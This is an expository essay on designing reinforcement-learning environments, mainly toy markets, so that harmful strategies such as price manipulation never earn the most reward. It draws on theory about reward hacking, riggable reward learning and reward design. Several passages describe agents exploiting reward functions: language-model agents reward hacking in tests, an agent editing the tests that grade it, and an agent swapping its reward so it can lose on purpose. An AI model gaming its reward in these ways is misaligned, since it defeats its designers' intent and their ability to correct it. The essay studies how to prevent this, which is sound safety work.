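# Designing environments where harmful strategies are never optimal

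## Three ways to stop harm from paying

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical score, the reward. Everything the agent acts on is its environment. An agent that becomes good at this will use a harmful strategy whenever that strategy earns the most reward. Designers can try to make an agent that forgoes that reward, or they can build the environment so that harm gains the agent nothing. The most exact results on building such environments come from finance, where economists have worked out how prices must respond to trades so that nobody can make money by moving a price with their trades and then reversing those trades.

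### A ten-step market

A small invented market can introduce the vocabulary. A share initially trades at 100 dollars. An agent starts with no shares and has ten steps. At each step it may buy one share, wait, or sell everything it holds, and at the tenth it must sell any shares it has left. Every order permanently moves the price, then fills at the new price. Purchases raise the price and sales lower it, and the change in dollars is the square root of the number of shares traded. Buying one share therefore raises the price by 1 dollar, and selling nine lowers it by 3 dollars.

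The agent knows nothing about the company behind the share, and if it waits at all ten steps it earns nothing. If it instead buys one share at each of the first nine steps, it pays 101 dollars, then 102, and so on up to 109, for a total of 945. At the tenth step it sells all nine shares, which lowers the price from 109 to 106, and receives 954 dollars. It has made 9 dollars at the expense of whoever took the other side of its orders, and the price is now 106 although no news has arrived.

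The *state* is the situation in which the agent chooses, which here consists of the number of shares it holds, the current price and the current step. Its *actions* are buying, waiting and selling. The *reward* is the cash it receives or spends at each step, so the trade just described brings nine negative rewards and then a large positive one. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, such as "always wait" or "buy until the last step, then sell". A policy is *optimal* if no other policy earns more expected total reward. In this market, the optimal policy is to buy nine times and then sell. Shorter runs of purchases earn less, and a run of five loses a little over a dollar. An agent that considered only the next reward would never start buying, because every purchase costs money, but reinforcement learning aims to maximize the total reward.

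Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the standard formal version. A finite Markov decision process has finite sets of states and actions, and a function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the next state $s'$ and the reward $r$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and solving the process means finding a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

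The chapter defines the environment as everything the agent cannot change at will, including the calculation of the reward. The assumption that the agent cannot change this calculation fails when it can edit the tests that grade its work.

### What a designer can change

If the designer of the ten-step market treats buying shares and selling them back as harmful when the profit comes only from the agent's own effect on the price, then the nine-share trade is an *exploit*. An exploit is a harmful strategy that earns more than the best harmless one in the environment as built. The designer can remove the exploit by changing how the environment responds to actions, what earns reward, or which policies the agent may use.

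The first way is to change how the environment responds to the agent's trades. If a sale of nine shares lowers the price by 9 dollars instead of 3, the agent still buys its shares for 945 dollars but now sells them at 100 dollars each for 900, a loss of 45. Every other way of buying and selling back also loses money, so waiting becomes optimal. The agent can trade as freely as before, and its reward is still cash.

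Most of reinforcement learning treats the environment as fixed. *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Metelli, Mutti and Restelli, 2018) relaxes this assumption by searching for the best combination of environment and policy from the sets available. The designer's aim is to help the agent, much as a driver picks the right tyres before setting off. *Learning to Design Games* (2017) includes the hostile case, in which the environment adapts to lower the reward that the agent is trying to raise. Preventing exploits falls somewhere between the two, because the designer has its own goal but doesn't object to reward the agent earns harmlessly.

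*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) describes a way for a person to reduce a robot's harmful side effects by changing its surroundings. In the paper's example, a robot pushes a box to a goal by the quickest route and dirties a rug on the way, because its model of the task doesn't include rugs. Teaching the robot about rugs would take feedback and perhaps a redesign, so a person rearranges the room instead. The person watches sample runs of the robot's best policy, estimates the damage, and picks the change that prevents the most damage for the effort it takes. The robot then plans again in the altered room, and if it can no longer do its job acceptably, the person undoes the change. The robot doesn't need to know about the harm, but someone must be able to rearrange the room.

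The designer could also leave the price rule alone and change the reward. If the designer subtracts $1 from the agent's score for every share it buys or sells, the nine-share trade, which involves eighteen such shares, goes from a gain of $9 to a loss of $9. A charge of 40 cents a share is too small, because the agent still comes out $1.80 ahead. A reward can also fail because it is given for the wrong thing. Sutton and Barto's chapter warns against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it may find a way to capture pieces and still lose the game.

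Finally, the designer can limit the policies available to the agent. If the agent may not hold more than five shares, any purchase followed by a sale loses at least a dollar with the three actions it has, so it will wait. In theory, a prohibition is an extreme kind of reward. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) treats prohibitions and rewards with a single reward schedule, in which a designer can rule out an action by setting its payoff at minus infinity. In practice, a prohibition needs something that blocks the action, whereas a charge leaves the agent to weigh the charge against the gain.

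All three changes hurt an honest investor who places one order for nine shares. The repaired rule raises the price from 103 to 109 dollars a share. The charge costs the investor 9 dollars, and the cap on holdings prevents the purchase.

### Structure and restraint

All of these changes work on an agent that only maximises reward. An agent shows *restraint* when it could take the 9 dollars and declines. The two kinds of agent behave identically in the repaired market, so an observer can't tell them apart there. If the square-root rule returns, only the restrained agent still waits. An agent that moves to a new environment leaves the market changes behind but keeps any real restraint it has.

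In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) argues for structure in economic terms. Property rights make theft less rewarding than trade without making people less greedy. Chai sees the usual training of language models from human feedback as closer to policing, because a supervisor has to catch and correct each lapse, and proposes organising the parts of an AI system so that aligned behaviour is the most advantageous option for each part. Chai grants that no institution guarantees the best outcome, and aims only to make misalignment disadvantageous, easy to detect and possible to correct.

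Tests of language model agents provide some evidence on both approaches. These agents sometimes score well by a route the designer did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text-based games and found that instructions to abide by the law reduced the hacking but did not end it. For most of the models, hacking also became more common as the games got harder. This is a weakness of relying on restraint, because shortcuts are worth the most on hard tasks. For the structural approach, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that tightening the environment cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, while agents still completed about 83% of their tasks. The two tests used different tasks, so their figures cannot show which approach works better. Some exploits also remained after the environment was tightened, and closing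 known routes gives a weaker guarantee than proving that no route exists.

### Why markets are the best-studied case

Such proofs exist for markets. The same person can buy a security and later sell it, so anyone whose trades move the price could, in principle, profit from the movement. In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, Huberman and Stanzl imagine a market watcher who, like the agent in the ten-step market, has no opinion about where prices are going but has studied closely how trades change them.

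Harm is clearly defined here. The trader ends with the same holding it began with, so an expected profit that comes only from its own trades can't be mistaken for a return on investment. The profit is a sum of money, so nobody has to judge how bad it is, as someone must with a dirty rug. Because harm and profit are both well defined, mathematics can be used to work out which markets are safe. Huberman and Stanzl answered part of this question by proving that, for a market to be safe, a trade's lasting effect on the price must be proportional to the trade's size.

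The theorists wanted to know which descriptions of a market are believable, not how to design one. They reasoned that a market in which anyone could earn unlimited money by trading back and forth would not last. In a real market, how far an order moves the price results from the behaviour of liquidity providers, the firms that stand ready to take the other side of a trade and adjust their quotes as orders arrive. In a simulated market, somebody writes a rule for it. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) showed that a learning agent can find the flaw in a bad rule merely by maximising its reward.

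### How trades move prices

This effect is called *price impact*. Bouchaud (2017), in *Price Impact*, describes it as the correlation between an incoming order and the price change that follows. For a trader it is mostly a nuisance, because the first purchase pushes the price up and the second costs more on average. The correlation could arise in several ways. Traders may simply be good at buying just before a rise, in which case an uninformed trade would not move the price and a manipulator could not exploit the effect. Other traders may suspect that any order carries private information and revise their own estimates when they see it. Or the effect may be mechanical, with an extra purchase using up some of the shares on offer. In the last two cases, an uninformed trade also moves the price, which manipulation requires.

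The effects differ in how long they last. *Permanent* impact stays in the price, so every later trade, whoever makes it, starts from the new level. *Temporary* impact affects only the trade that causes it. The buyer pays extra, but the next trader finds the price where it was. With *transient* impact, the price jumps and then gradually falls back over minutes or days. *An overall view of key problems in algorithmic trading and recent progress* (2020) credits this division to the mathematicians Jim Gatheral and Alexander Schied.

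Whether a trader can profit by pushing a price and then trading back depends on the type of impact. Temporary impact doesn't help, because it has gone by the time the buyer starts selling. *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that models usually treat it as a plain cost on the current trade. Permanent impact made the nine-share trade profitable. With transient impact, the result depends on how quickly the impact fades compared with how quickly the trader can act. Transient impact also makes the decision process harder to write down, because the state must record how much of each earlier trade's effect is still in the price.

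According to Bouchaud's summary of the measurements, the price impact of real trades grows less than proportionally with trade size, and it fades. Treating impact as proportional and permanent may be a fair approximation only after averaging over days. In the ten-step market, impact also grows less than proportionally but does not fade, so the 9 dollars gained there are not evidence that the same trade would work on an actual exchange.

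An *impact model* here is the rule by which an agent's trades move the price now and later. It is different from an "impact penalty", the AI safety term for a penalty on an agent's side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) outlined such a penalty as an "impact regularizer", and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gave a formula for one.

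### What such a guarantee covers

The main appeal of a proof that every harmful strategy loses money is that it covers strategies the designer never thought of. Even a cleverer agent that searches longer won't find a profitable way to do harm. But the proof only covers incentives, and an agent may do harm even when it gains nothing by it.

Agents sometimes do harm by mistake. An agent that is still learning tries bad actions to discover that they are bad, and a trained one may settle on a policy slightly short of the best. In the repaired market, buying one share and selling it again loses only a dollar, so an agent that misses the optimum by a dollar might well do it. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein propose a stricter standard, robust shaping, which requires harm to stay within a tolerance under every policy that comes within a set distance of the best. In a market, that would mean checking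 how much money manipulation loses, as well as whether it loses any.

Malice is harder to deal with, because someone willing to lose 45 dollars to move the price to 109 for a moment can still do so. Bergemann and colleagues model this difficulty by making the agent's payoff the sum of the designer's reward and a private payoff that the designer cannot observe. If the agent's private payoff from moving the price is worth more than 45 dollars, the trade is again its best option.

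## Stating precisely what must never pay

In the repaired ten-step market, where every share traded moves the price by a dollar, buying one share and selling it again loses only a dollar. Whether that is enough depends on how well the agent optimises. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average, and let $H$ be the set of policies that the designer has declared harmful. If training stops somewhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable reward, the agent may end up with any policy in that band, so the designer needs

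$$\max_{\pi \in H} J(\pi) \;<\; \max_{\pi \notin H} J(\pi) - \varepsilon .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the agent's *optimisation error*, and the gap between the two maxima is the *margin*. If the margin is larger than $\varepsilon$, every policy in the band is harmless. If it is smaller, at least one harmful policy lies inside the band, and the rewards do not reliably steer the agent away from it.

### Why a tie is not enough

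If the only two policies in the original square-root market are waiting and the nine-share trade, a charge of 50 cents on each of the eighteen shares traded cancels the 9-dollar gain exactly. Both policies are then optimal, so an agent that picks the trade has still optimised perfectly.

With a charge of 51 cents, waiting beats trading by 18 cents. Suppose news also moves the price at random between orders, so that the result of a single nine-share trade has a standard deviation of 20 dollars. An agent that tries the trade 100 times and averages the results gets an estimate with a standard error of 2 dollars, so the trade will look profitable about 46% of the time. The agent would need roughly 49,000 tries before 18 cents equaled two standard errors. With a charge of 1 dollar, the trade loses 9 dollars on average, and 20 tries are enough to reach that threshold.

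A policy other than the one the designer was worried about may set the margin. Under the 1-dollar charge, buying one share and selling it loses only 3 dollars, so the margin in the full market is 3 dollars.

*Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) uses a stronger version of the condition. It studies an attacker who alters an agent's rewards and transitions so that the agent learns a policy the attacker has chosen. The attacker wants that policy to beat every other deterministic policy by at least $\varepsilon$. A designer who only wants to rule out harm can use a weaker condition, since it doesn't matter if harmless policies tie with one another.

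### The market test

For markets, Huberman and Stanzl gave a test in which nobody has to list the harmful policies by hand. Let $q_1, \dots, q_N$ be a sequence of trades, positive for purchases and negative for sales. The sequence is a *round trip* if the trades add up to zero, so that the trader finishes with the holding it began with. If trade $n$ goes through at price $p_n$, the profit is

$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n q_n - c,$$

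where $c$ stands for the fixed costs of trading. A *price manipulation* is a round trip whose expected profit is above zero. A market passes the test if it allows none, which is the same as requiring every round trip to have an expected cost of zero or more.

"Every" here includes orders of any permitted size, sequences that sell first and buy back later, and plans that change as prices come in. The trader has no private information, and both the news and the other traders' unexpected orders average out to zero, so an expected profit can only come from the trader's own effect on the price. One sequence with an expected profit is enough to fail a market, so the nine-share trade fails the ten-step market. Showing that a market passes requires a proof that no sequence has an expected profit.

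For short sequences the proof can be plain algebra. Suppose there are three trades and each moves the price in proportion to its size, but by a different amount per share at each step. Suppose also that the whole effect of the first trade lasts. The first trade must cancel the other two, and the expected cost before fixed costs then reduces to

$$\mu_2 q_2^2 + \lambda_2 q_2 q_3 + \mu_3 q_3^2 ,$$

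where $\mu_n$ is the immediate price move per share at trade $n$ and $\lambda_2$ is the part of the second trade's move that lasts. This expression is never negative as long as $\mu_2$ and $\mu_3$ are not negative and $\mu_2\mu_3 \ge \lambda_2^2/4$. Checking those few inequalities deals with infinitely many round trips. Huberman and Stanzl extend the calculation to any number of trades by arranging the coefficients in a matrix.

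The market test doesn't require a margin. Doing nothing is a round trip with zero profit, and other round trips may tie with it. Huberman and Stanzl also define a stricter property, *strong viability*, under which doing nothing is the trader's only optimal plan. This rules out ties, but the margin could still be as small as a cent.

### Comparing every pair of policies

The designer and the trader in these markets count the same dollars. In most other environments the designer cares about something that the reward measures only roughly, so there is a *true reward* and a *proxy* that the agent actually maximises. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to push the proxy up. They define two rewards as *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

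$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and a change of policy that raises one of them never lowers the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values twice as much. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for every room can also be hackable. It is unhackable if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, even though the owner values the kitchen more than the other two rooms combined.

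These examples involve only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. There are far more policies that choose actions at random. Suppose the policy set contains an *open set*, a group of policies whose action probabilities can all shift slightly in any direction without leaving the group. Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards can then be unhackable only if one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value, or the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies identically. Under this condition, any useful simplification of the true reward is hackable.

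The reason is that expected reward is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. In the space of these visit counts, each reward has one fixed direction of steepest improvement. If two rewards have different directions, some small step improves one and worsens the other, and an open set always has room for that step. It doesn't help to consider only policies close to the proxy's optimum, or only those that are almost deterministic, because both groups contain open sets.

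The answer changes for a finite set of policies, because there are gaps between its members. Skalse and colleagues stated that for any true reward and any finite set, some proxy is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent, provided that at least two of the policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper mostly about agents that plan inside flawed simulations, corrected the condition to require that the visit counts not all lie on a single line. The visit counts of two policies always do, and the original statement fails for them. If the true reward ranks waiting above the nine-share trade, a proxy can only rank them the same way, which makes it equivalent, reverse them, which makes it hackable, or tie them, which makes it trivial. With three policies whose visit counts are not on a line, a proxy can tie two of them and still rank the third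 differently.

The general proof also relies on a tie. It gradually turns the true reward towards its opposite and stops when two policies first become equal in value. If those two are the best harmless policy and a harmful one, the resulting proxy is unhackable but has no margin between them.

Neither unhackability nor the margin condition implies the other. A constant reward is unhackable whatever the true reward is, but it fails the margin condition because it gives the agent no reason to avoid harm. The repaired market meets the margin condition, but its reward can still be hackable. Suppose the designer measures harm by the number of shares traded in round trips. Four separate one-share round trips lose 4 dollars and involve eight shares, while one three-share round trip loses 6 dollars and involves six. The four small trips lose less money, but the designer prefers the single larger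 one, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The agent still chooses neither option, because waiting is better than both.

Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. Under it, a dishwashing robot's reward can be faulted because some policy might leave the dishes dirty but solve climate change, although a robot learning to wash up is unlikely to find that policy. Other researchers have since used narrower tests. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, follow an earlier definition under which hacking occurs if training on the proxy leaves the agent with less true reward than a given reference policy. They prove a lower bound on the improvement over the reference policy, but only for agents that stay within the situations and actions that policy already visits. If the reference policy never buys nine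 shares in a row, the bound does not cover an agent that makes the nine-share trade.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tests only whether the policy that is optimal for the proxy earns less true reward than the best policy could. This test is closer to what an environment designer needs, and it leaves more room for repair, since correcting the reward on a few transitions may be enough. But it assumes that the agent finds the proxy's exact optimum, so it has the same problem with near ties.

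### When the agent can affect what it will be rewarded for

Some agents learn what to value, for example by asking people, while acting on what they have learned so far. Such an agent may have a reason to influence the answers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking would bring a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can pick its own reward by choosing whom to ask.

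Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent's expected final reward function is the same whatever policy it follows. They call it *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change. For example, a child might learn which of two careers to pursue by asking one of its parents. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals such a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the odds are even whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But the child still has some influence, because when the parents disagree, the career depends on which one it asks.

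An unriggable process resembles a price that a trader cannot push in expectation. In both cases, today's value equals the expected later value whatever the agent does. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. If a share price behaved like this under every trading plan, each trade would take place at the expected final price. The trades in a round trip add up to zero shares, so the expected profit would be zero. The market test is easier to pass because it only requires that pushing the price isn't profitable. In the repaired market, an agent can still push the price up by 9 dollars.

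Holding the expectation fixed gives weaker protection for learned rewards than for prices. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides which side it plays, and normally the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

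Riggable processes produce stranger behaviour. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whichever career it adopts. The child still asks her, because it gets a total of 9 that way and only 1 through the father, even though asking her is worse for both a future banker and a future doctor. In a small grid-world experiment, an agent that knew both parents would say "doctor" avoided asking and went straight for the money. It earned 4.9 by its own uncertain estimate, but −0.1 by the reward its parents would have confirmed.

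One remedy is to define the reward by something the agent can't affect, such as the reward people would have written down if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still tamper with what people actually write down, but it learns nothing from doing so about what they would have written. But someone has to define such a reward carefully in advance. Armstrong and colleagues think a process that lets people modify the reward while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, which is a problem because people will often want to correct an agent after seeing it act.

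### Finding an environment that passes

All these tests apply to an environment that somebody has already proposed. A separate literature studies how to find one. In 2009 Zhang, Chen and Parkes, in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, set out a framework in which an interested party makes limited changes to an environment to influence an agent's decisions. The party may know fully or only partly how the agent decides. Zhang and Parkes, in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, give everyday examples, including a teacher who wants to encourage certain study habits and an online shop that wants customers to write reviews.

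*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) has the closest match to the margin condition. The designer marks certain actions in certain states as inadmissible, then looks for a reward under which every deterministic policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum avoids those actions. Among such rewards, the designer wants one that is close to the original reward and leads the agent to do well under the original.

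A one-step example illustrates the solution from Banihashem and colleagues. Suppose waiting earns 0, the nine-share trade earns 9, and waiting must beat the trade by at least 1. The designer could cut the reward for the trade by 10. But Banihashem and colleagues measure the size of a change as the square root of the sum of squares, so raising the reward for waiting to 5 and lowering the reward for the trade to 4 is a smaller change, about 7.1 instead of 10. In a training environment rewards are just numbers, but with real money the smaller change can be more expensive, since an exchange that adopted it would pay people 5 dollars to do nothing.

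A suitable reward exists whenever there is at least one admissible policy, because the designer can attach a huge penalty to every inadmissible action. But finding the *smallest* sufficient change to the reward is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Banihashem and colleagues show that it is hard even to approximate the smallest change to within a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of state-action pairs. The problem is hard because there can be exponentially many admissible policies, and any of them might be the one that requires the smallest change. This difficulty disappears when actions don't affect what happens next, since the designer can then treat each state separately.

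For the general case, the paper offers a search algorithm and tests it on three small grids. In one, the agent prefers to walk on grass that the designer wants to protect. The algorithm kept the agent off the grass but sent it to a different, less rewarding goal, because guiding it around the grass to its original goal would have required larger changes to the reward.

### Which profits, over how long, and for how many agents

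A designer who adopts the margin condition still has to decide what $J$ measures. Huberman and Stanzl's main results concern a risk-adjusted test. They define a *quasi-arbitrage* as a series of ever larger round trips in which expected profit and its ratio to the standard deviation of profit both grow without limit. In one of their examples, the price rises by 1 dollar for every share bought in the first two trades, and the third trade doesn't move it. Buying $q$ shares twice and then selling all of them has an expected profit of $q^2$ dollars, while the standard deviation grows only in proportion to $q$, so a large enough trade is almost certain to make money.

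Ruling out only quasi-arbitrage suits the economists' purpose, but it is too weak for a designer. Nobody can earn more than 9 dollars in the ten-step market, so it contains no quasi-arbitrage, but the agent's best policy is still to manipulate the price. An agent that maximises expected reward will pursue the 9 dollars however uncertain they are, so the designer should test expected profit. If the training objective penalises risk, $J$ should include the same penalty.

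The length of the task matters as much. With six steps instead of ten, the square-root market would pass, because every round trip loses at least a dollar. At seven steps, the agent can buy six shares, sell them and gain 30 cents. The 1-dollar charge works at ten steps, but at thirteen the agent can buy twelve shares, sell them and come out 43 cents ahead after paying the charge. Huberman and Stanzl's proofs use the same effect, since the profit from a long manipulation can grow with the square of the number of trades, and any cost that grows more slowly is eventually too small. Under the repaired rule, round trips lose money at every length. A designer who can't be sure how long an agent will run needs a proof that covers every length.

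The number of agents is the hardest of these choices, because the market test treats everyone else's orders as noise. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2004) shows that if one trader is forced to sell, others will sell too, which drives the price down too far, and then buy back. The repaired market permits this if agents may sell borrowed shares. Suppose one agent has to sell nine shares at a price of 100 dollars. A second agent anticipates this and sells one share first, at 99. The forced sale takes the price down to 90, and the second agent buys its share back at 91, for a profit of 8 dollars. The first agent receives 9 dollars less than it would have without the second agent's trades. Because the profit comes from somebody else's effect on the price, this isn't price manipulation by Huberman and Stanzl's definition, and a market can pass their test and still reward it. To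 rule it out, the designer would have to calculate what each agent can earn given what the others might do.

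## Lasting effects: why price impact must be linear

A share trades at 100 dollars, and each order fills halfway between the price before it and the price after it. A trader buys one share four times and then sells all four in a single order. If impact is permanent and linear, at 1 dollar a share, the purchases fill at 100.50, 101.50, 102.50 and 103.50 dollars and cost 408 in total. The sale takes the price from 104 back to 100 and fills at 102, so it brings in 408 and the trader breaks even.

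If the price instead moves by the square root of the order size, the four single-share purchases still cost 408 dollars, because the square root of one is one. But the sale of all four shares lowers the price by only 2 dollars, so it fills at 103 and brings in 412, a gain of 4 dollars. If the price moves by the square of the order size, this plan loses money and the reverse plan makes money. Buying four shares at once lifts the price to 116 and costs 432 dollars. Selling them one at a time brings in 115.50, 114.50, 113.50 and 112.50, a total of 456 and a gain of 24 dollars.

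In both cases the trader buys in order sizes that move the price a lot per share and sells in sizes that move it little. This is impossible under a linear rule, because every order size moves the price by the same amount per share. Huberman and Stanzl proved that traders can exploit any other shape, provided the rule stays the same over time and they can trade often enough.

### The theorem and its proof

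Their model uses two functions of the order size $q$, which is negative for a sale. The *price-impact function* $P(q)$ is the distance between the current quote and the price at which the order fills. The *price-update function* $U(q)$, or permanent impact, is the distance the quote has moved by the time the next order arrives. Temporary impact is $P(q) - U(q)$. In the ten-step market, $P$ and $U$ are equal because orders fill at the new price. In the example above, $P$ is half of $U$.

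*Time independence* means that $P$ and $U$ are the same functions in every period. Under this assumption, if no round trip of any length has a positive expected profit, then $U(q) = \lambda q$ for some $\lambda \ge 0$. The proof finds a round trip with positive expected profit for each way $U$ could fail to be linear.

First, purchases and sales of the same size must move the price equally far. Suppose buying a share raises the price by 1 dollar, selling one lowers it by 90 cents, and orders fill at the new price. A trader who buys one share twenty times and then sells one share twenty times makes 1 dollar. With nineteen of each the trader breaks even, and with fewer it loses. In general, $m$ purchases of $q$ shares followed by $m$ sales of $q$ shares have an expected profit of

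$$\frac{m^2}{2}\, q\,\bigl[U(q) + U(-q)\bigr]$$

plus terms that grow more slowly than $m^2$. If the bracket is positive, a large enough $m$ makes the whole plan profitable. If it is negative, the trader sells first and buys back later.

Next, $U$ cannot jump at any size other than zero. If impact jumped just above 100 shares, a trader could profit by buying in orders slightly larger than 100 and selling in orders of exactly 100. The rest of the proof can then consider only sizes that are whole numbers or fractions, since these come arbitrarily close to any other size.

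The main step generalises the four-share example. A trader buys $mq$ shares one at a time and then sells them in $m$ orders of $q$ shares. The leading term of the expected profit is

$$\frac{m^2}{2}\, q\,\bigl[q\,U(1) - U(q)\bigr].$$

When orders fill at the midpoint, this is the entire profit. With $m = 1$ and $q = 4$, square-root impact gives $2 \times (4 - 2) = 4$ dollars, as before. If $U(q)$ is larger than $q\,U(1)$, the trader buys in blocks and sells one unit at a time, and squared impact gives $2 \times (16 - 4) = 24$ dollars. For both plans to be unprofitable, $U(q)$ must equal $q\,U(1)$ for every $q$, so $U$ must be a straight line.

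So far the argument has ignored other traders. Their orders arrive together with the trader's, and the price responds to the total, so these plans show only that the *expected* update must be linear. Huberman and Stanzl show that if the other orders follow a normal distribution, $U$ itself must be linear, because averaging a nonlinear function over a normal distribution cannot produce a linear one. With other distributions, $U$ may include a nonlinear term, but that term must average to zero whatever order the trader submits.

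### Why risk does not protect the market

All of these profits grow with the square of $m$, while risk grows more slowly. Suppose news moves the price between orders with a standard deviation of 1 dollar. Under square-root impact, the four-share round trip has an expected profit of 4 dollars and a standard deviation of about 5.50, so the trader often loses money. If the trader instead buys 400 shares one at a time and sells them in 100 orders of four, the expected profit is 40,000 dollars and the standard deviation is about 5,200. The ratio of expected profit to standard deviation rises from 0.7 to 7.7, and it keeps rising with longer plans.

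Lengthening the plan this way produces a quasi-arbitrage, and even a cautious trader would always want more of it. Huberman and Stanzl therefore get the same theorem from a weaker requirement. Permanent impact must be linear even if the market rules out only quasi-arbitrage.

Contrary to the theorem, several researchers who estimated permanent impact from trading records had found that it was not linear in trade size. Others had found that large purchases move prices further than large sales, or the opposite. Taken literally, these estimates imply that traders could manipulate those markets. Huberman and Stanzl suggest instead that the response to trades may change over time, or that the researchers may have counted temporary effects as permanent.

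### What temporary impact may look like

Temporary impact has much more freedom. Suppose $U(q) = \lambda q$ and every order fills at the midpoint. The impact cost of a sequence of trades then adds up to

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\Bigl(\sum_n q_n\Bigr)^2,$$

which is zero for a round trip, because its trades sum to zero. Every round trip breaks even, in whatever order and sizes the trader arranges it. If an order fills at a price worse than the midpoint, the difference is a pure loss. The market therefore stays safe if purchases fill at least halfway towards the new price, $P(q) \ge U(q)/2$, and sales mirror purchases. Above that floor $P$ can have almost any shape, so it can include a gap between buying and selling prices, or costs that rise steeply for large orders.

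Even though $U$ is linear, falling below the floor lets a trader profit from a round trip. If orders of some size fill less than halfway from the old price to the new one, a trader makes money every time by buying that amount and selling it back.

*When Hedging Changes the Payoff* (Itkin and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2026) uses a cost that is curved but stays above the floor. It studies a trader who hedges an option by trading the underlying share, which moves the price that determines the option's payoff. In one example, permanent impact is linear, while the cost of filling an order follows a square root for small orders and then switches to half the permanent impact. If an order of $q$ shares moves the quote by $q$ dollars and fills $\sqrt{q}$ dollars from the old quote, the switch must come at four shares, where $\sqrt{q}$ equals $q/2$. Without the switch, a trader could start from a quote of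 100 dollars, buy nine shares at 103, see the quote rise to 109, and sell all nine at 106 for a gain of 27 dollars.

### Rules that change over time, and markets with several shares

Linear impact can also fail to prevent manipulation if its slope changes over time. Suppose each share traded moves the price by 1 dollar in the morning and 90 cents in the afternoon, with orders filling at the new price. A trader who buys twenty shares one at a time in the morning and sells them one at a time in the afternoon makes 1 dollar, by the same arithmetic as when purchases and sales have unequal impact. If trades instead move the price more in the afternoon, a trader who pushes the price in the morning and reverses the trades later loses money.

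The size of a safe fall in the slope depends on how many trades remain. If only three remain and all fill at the new price, the inequality for three-trade sequences allows the slope at the third to be as low as a quarter of the slope at the second. Fischer Black had conjectured that in Albert Kyle's 1985 model of insider trading, uninformed traders could profit by pretending to be informed. Huberman and Stanzl use the inequality for longer sequences to show that they can't, because the slopes in the model's equilibrium are almost constant.

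In a market with several shares, trades in one may move the price of another. To prevent exploits, trades in share A must move the price of share B by exactly as much as trades in B move the price of A. Huberman and Stanzl give an example in which buying A raises its own price by 1 dollar and the price of B by 50 cents, while buying B raises only the price of B, by 1 dollar. Sales have the opposite effects. A trader buys three of B, then eight of A, then sells the three of B and then the eight of A, always one share at a time. The trades in A lose 8 dollars, but the trades in B gain 9 because the purchases of A raised the price of B by 4 dollars while the trader held it. A designer who checked each share separately would miss this exploit, because both shares' rules are linear.

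### Guéant's exception

Most measurements show the impact of large orders growing more like the square root of order size than linearly. Guéant (2013), in *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear*, allows for this without allowing manipulation by making the effect of each trade depend on how much the trader has already bought or sold. If $x$ is the net number of shares bought since the start, a very small purchase $dx$ moves the price by $f(|x|)\,dx$, where $f$ decreases as $|x|$ grows. Guéant reasons that once a large order begins, other participants expect more of it and offer more volume, which reduces the effect of the remaining trades.

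Adding up the small moves gives a price of

$$S_0 + F(x), \qquad F(x) = \int_0^x f(|y|)\,dy ,$$

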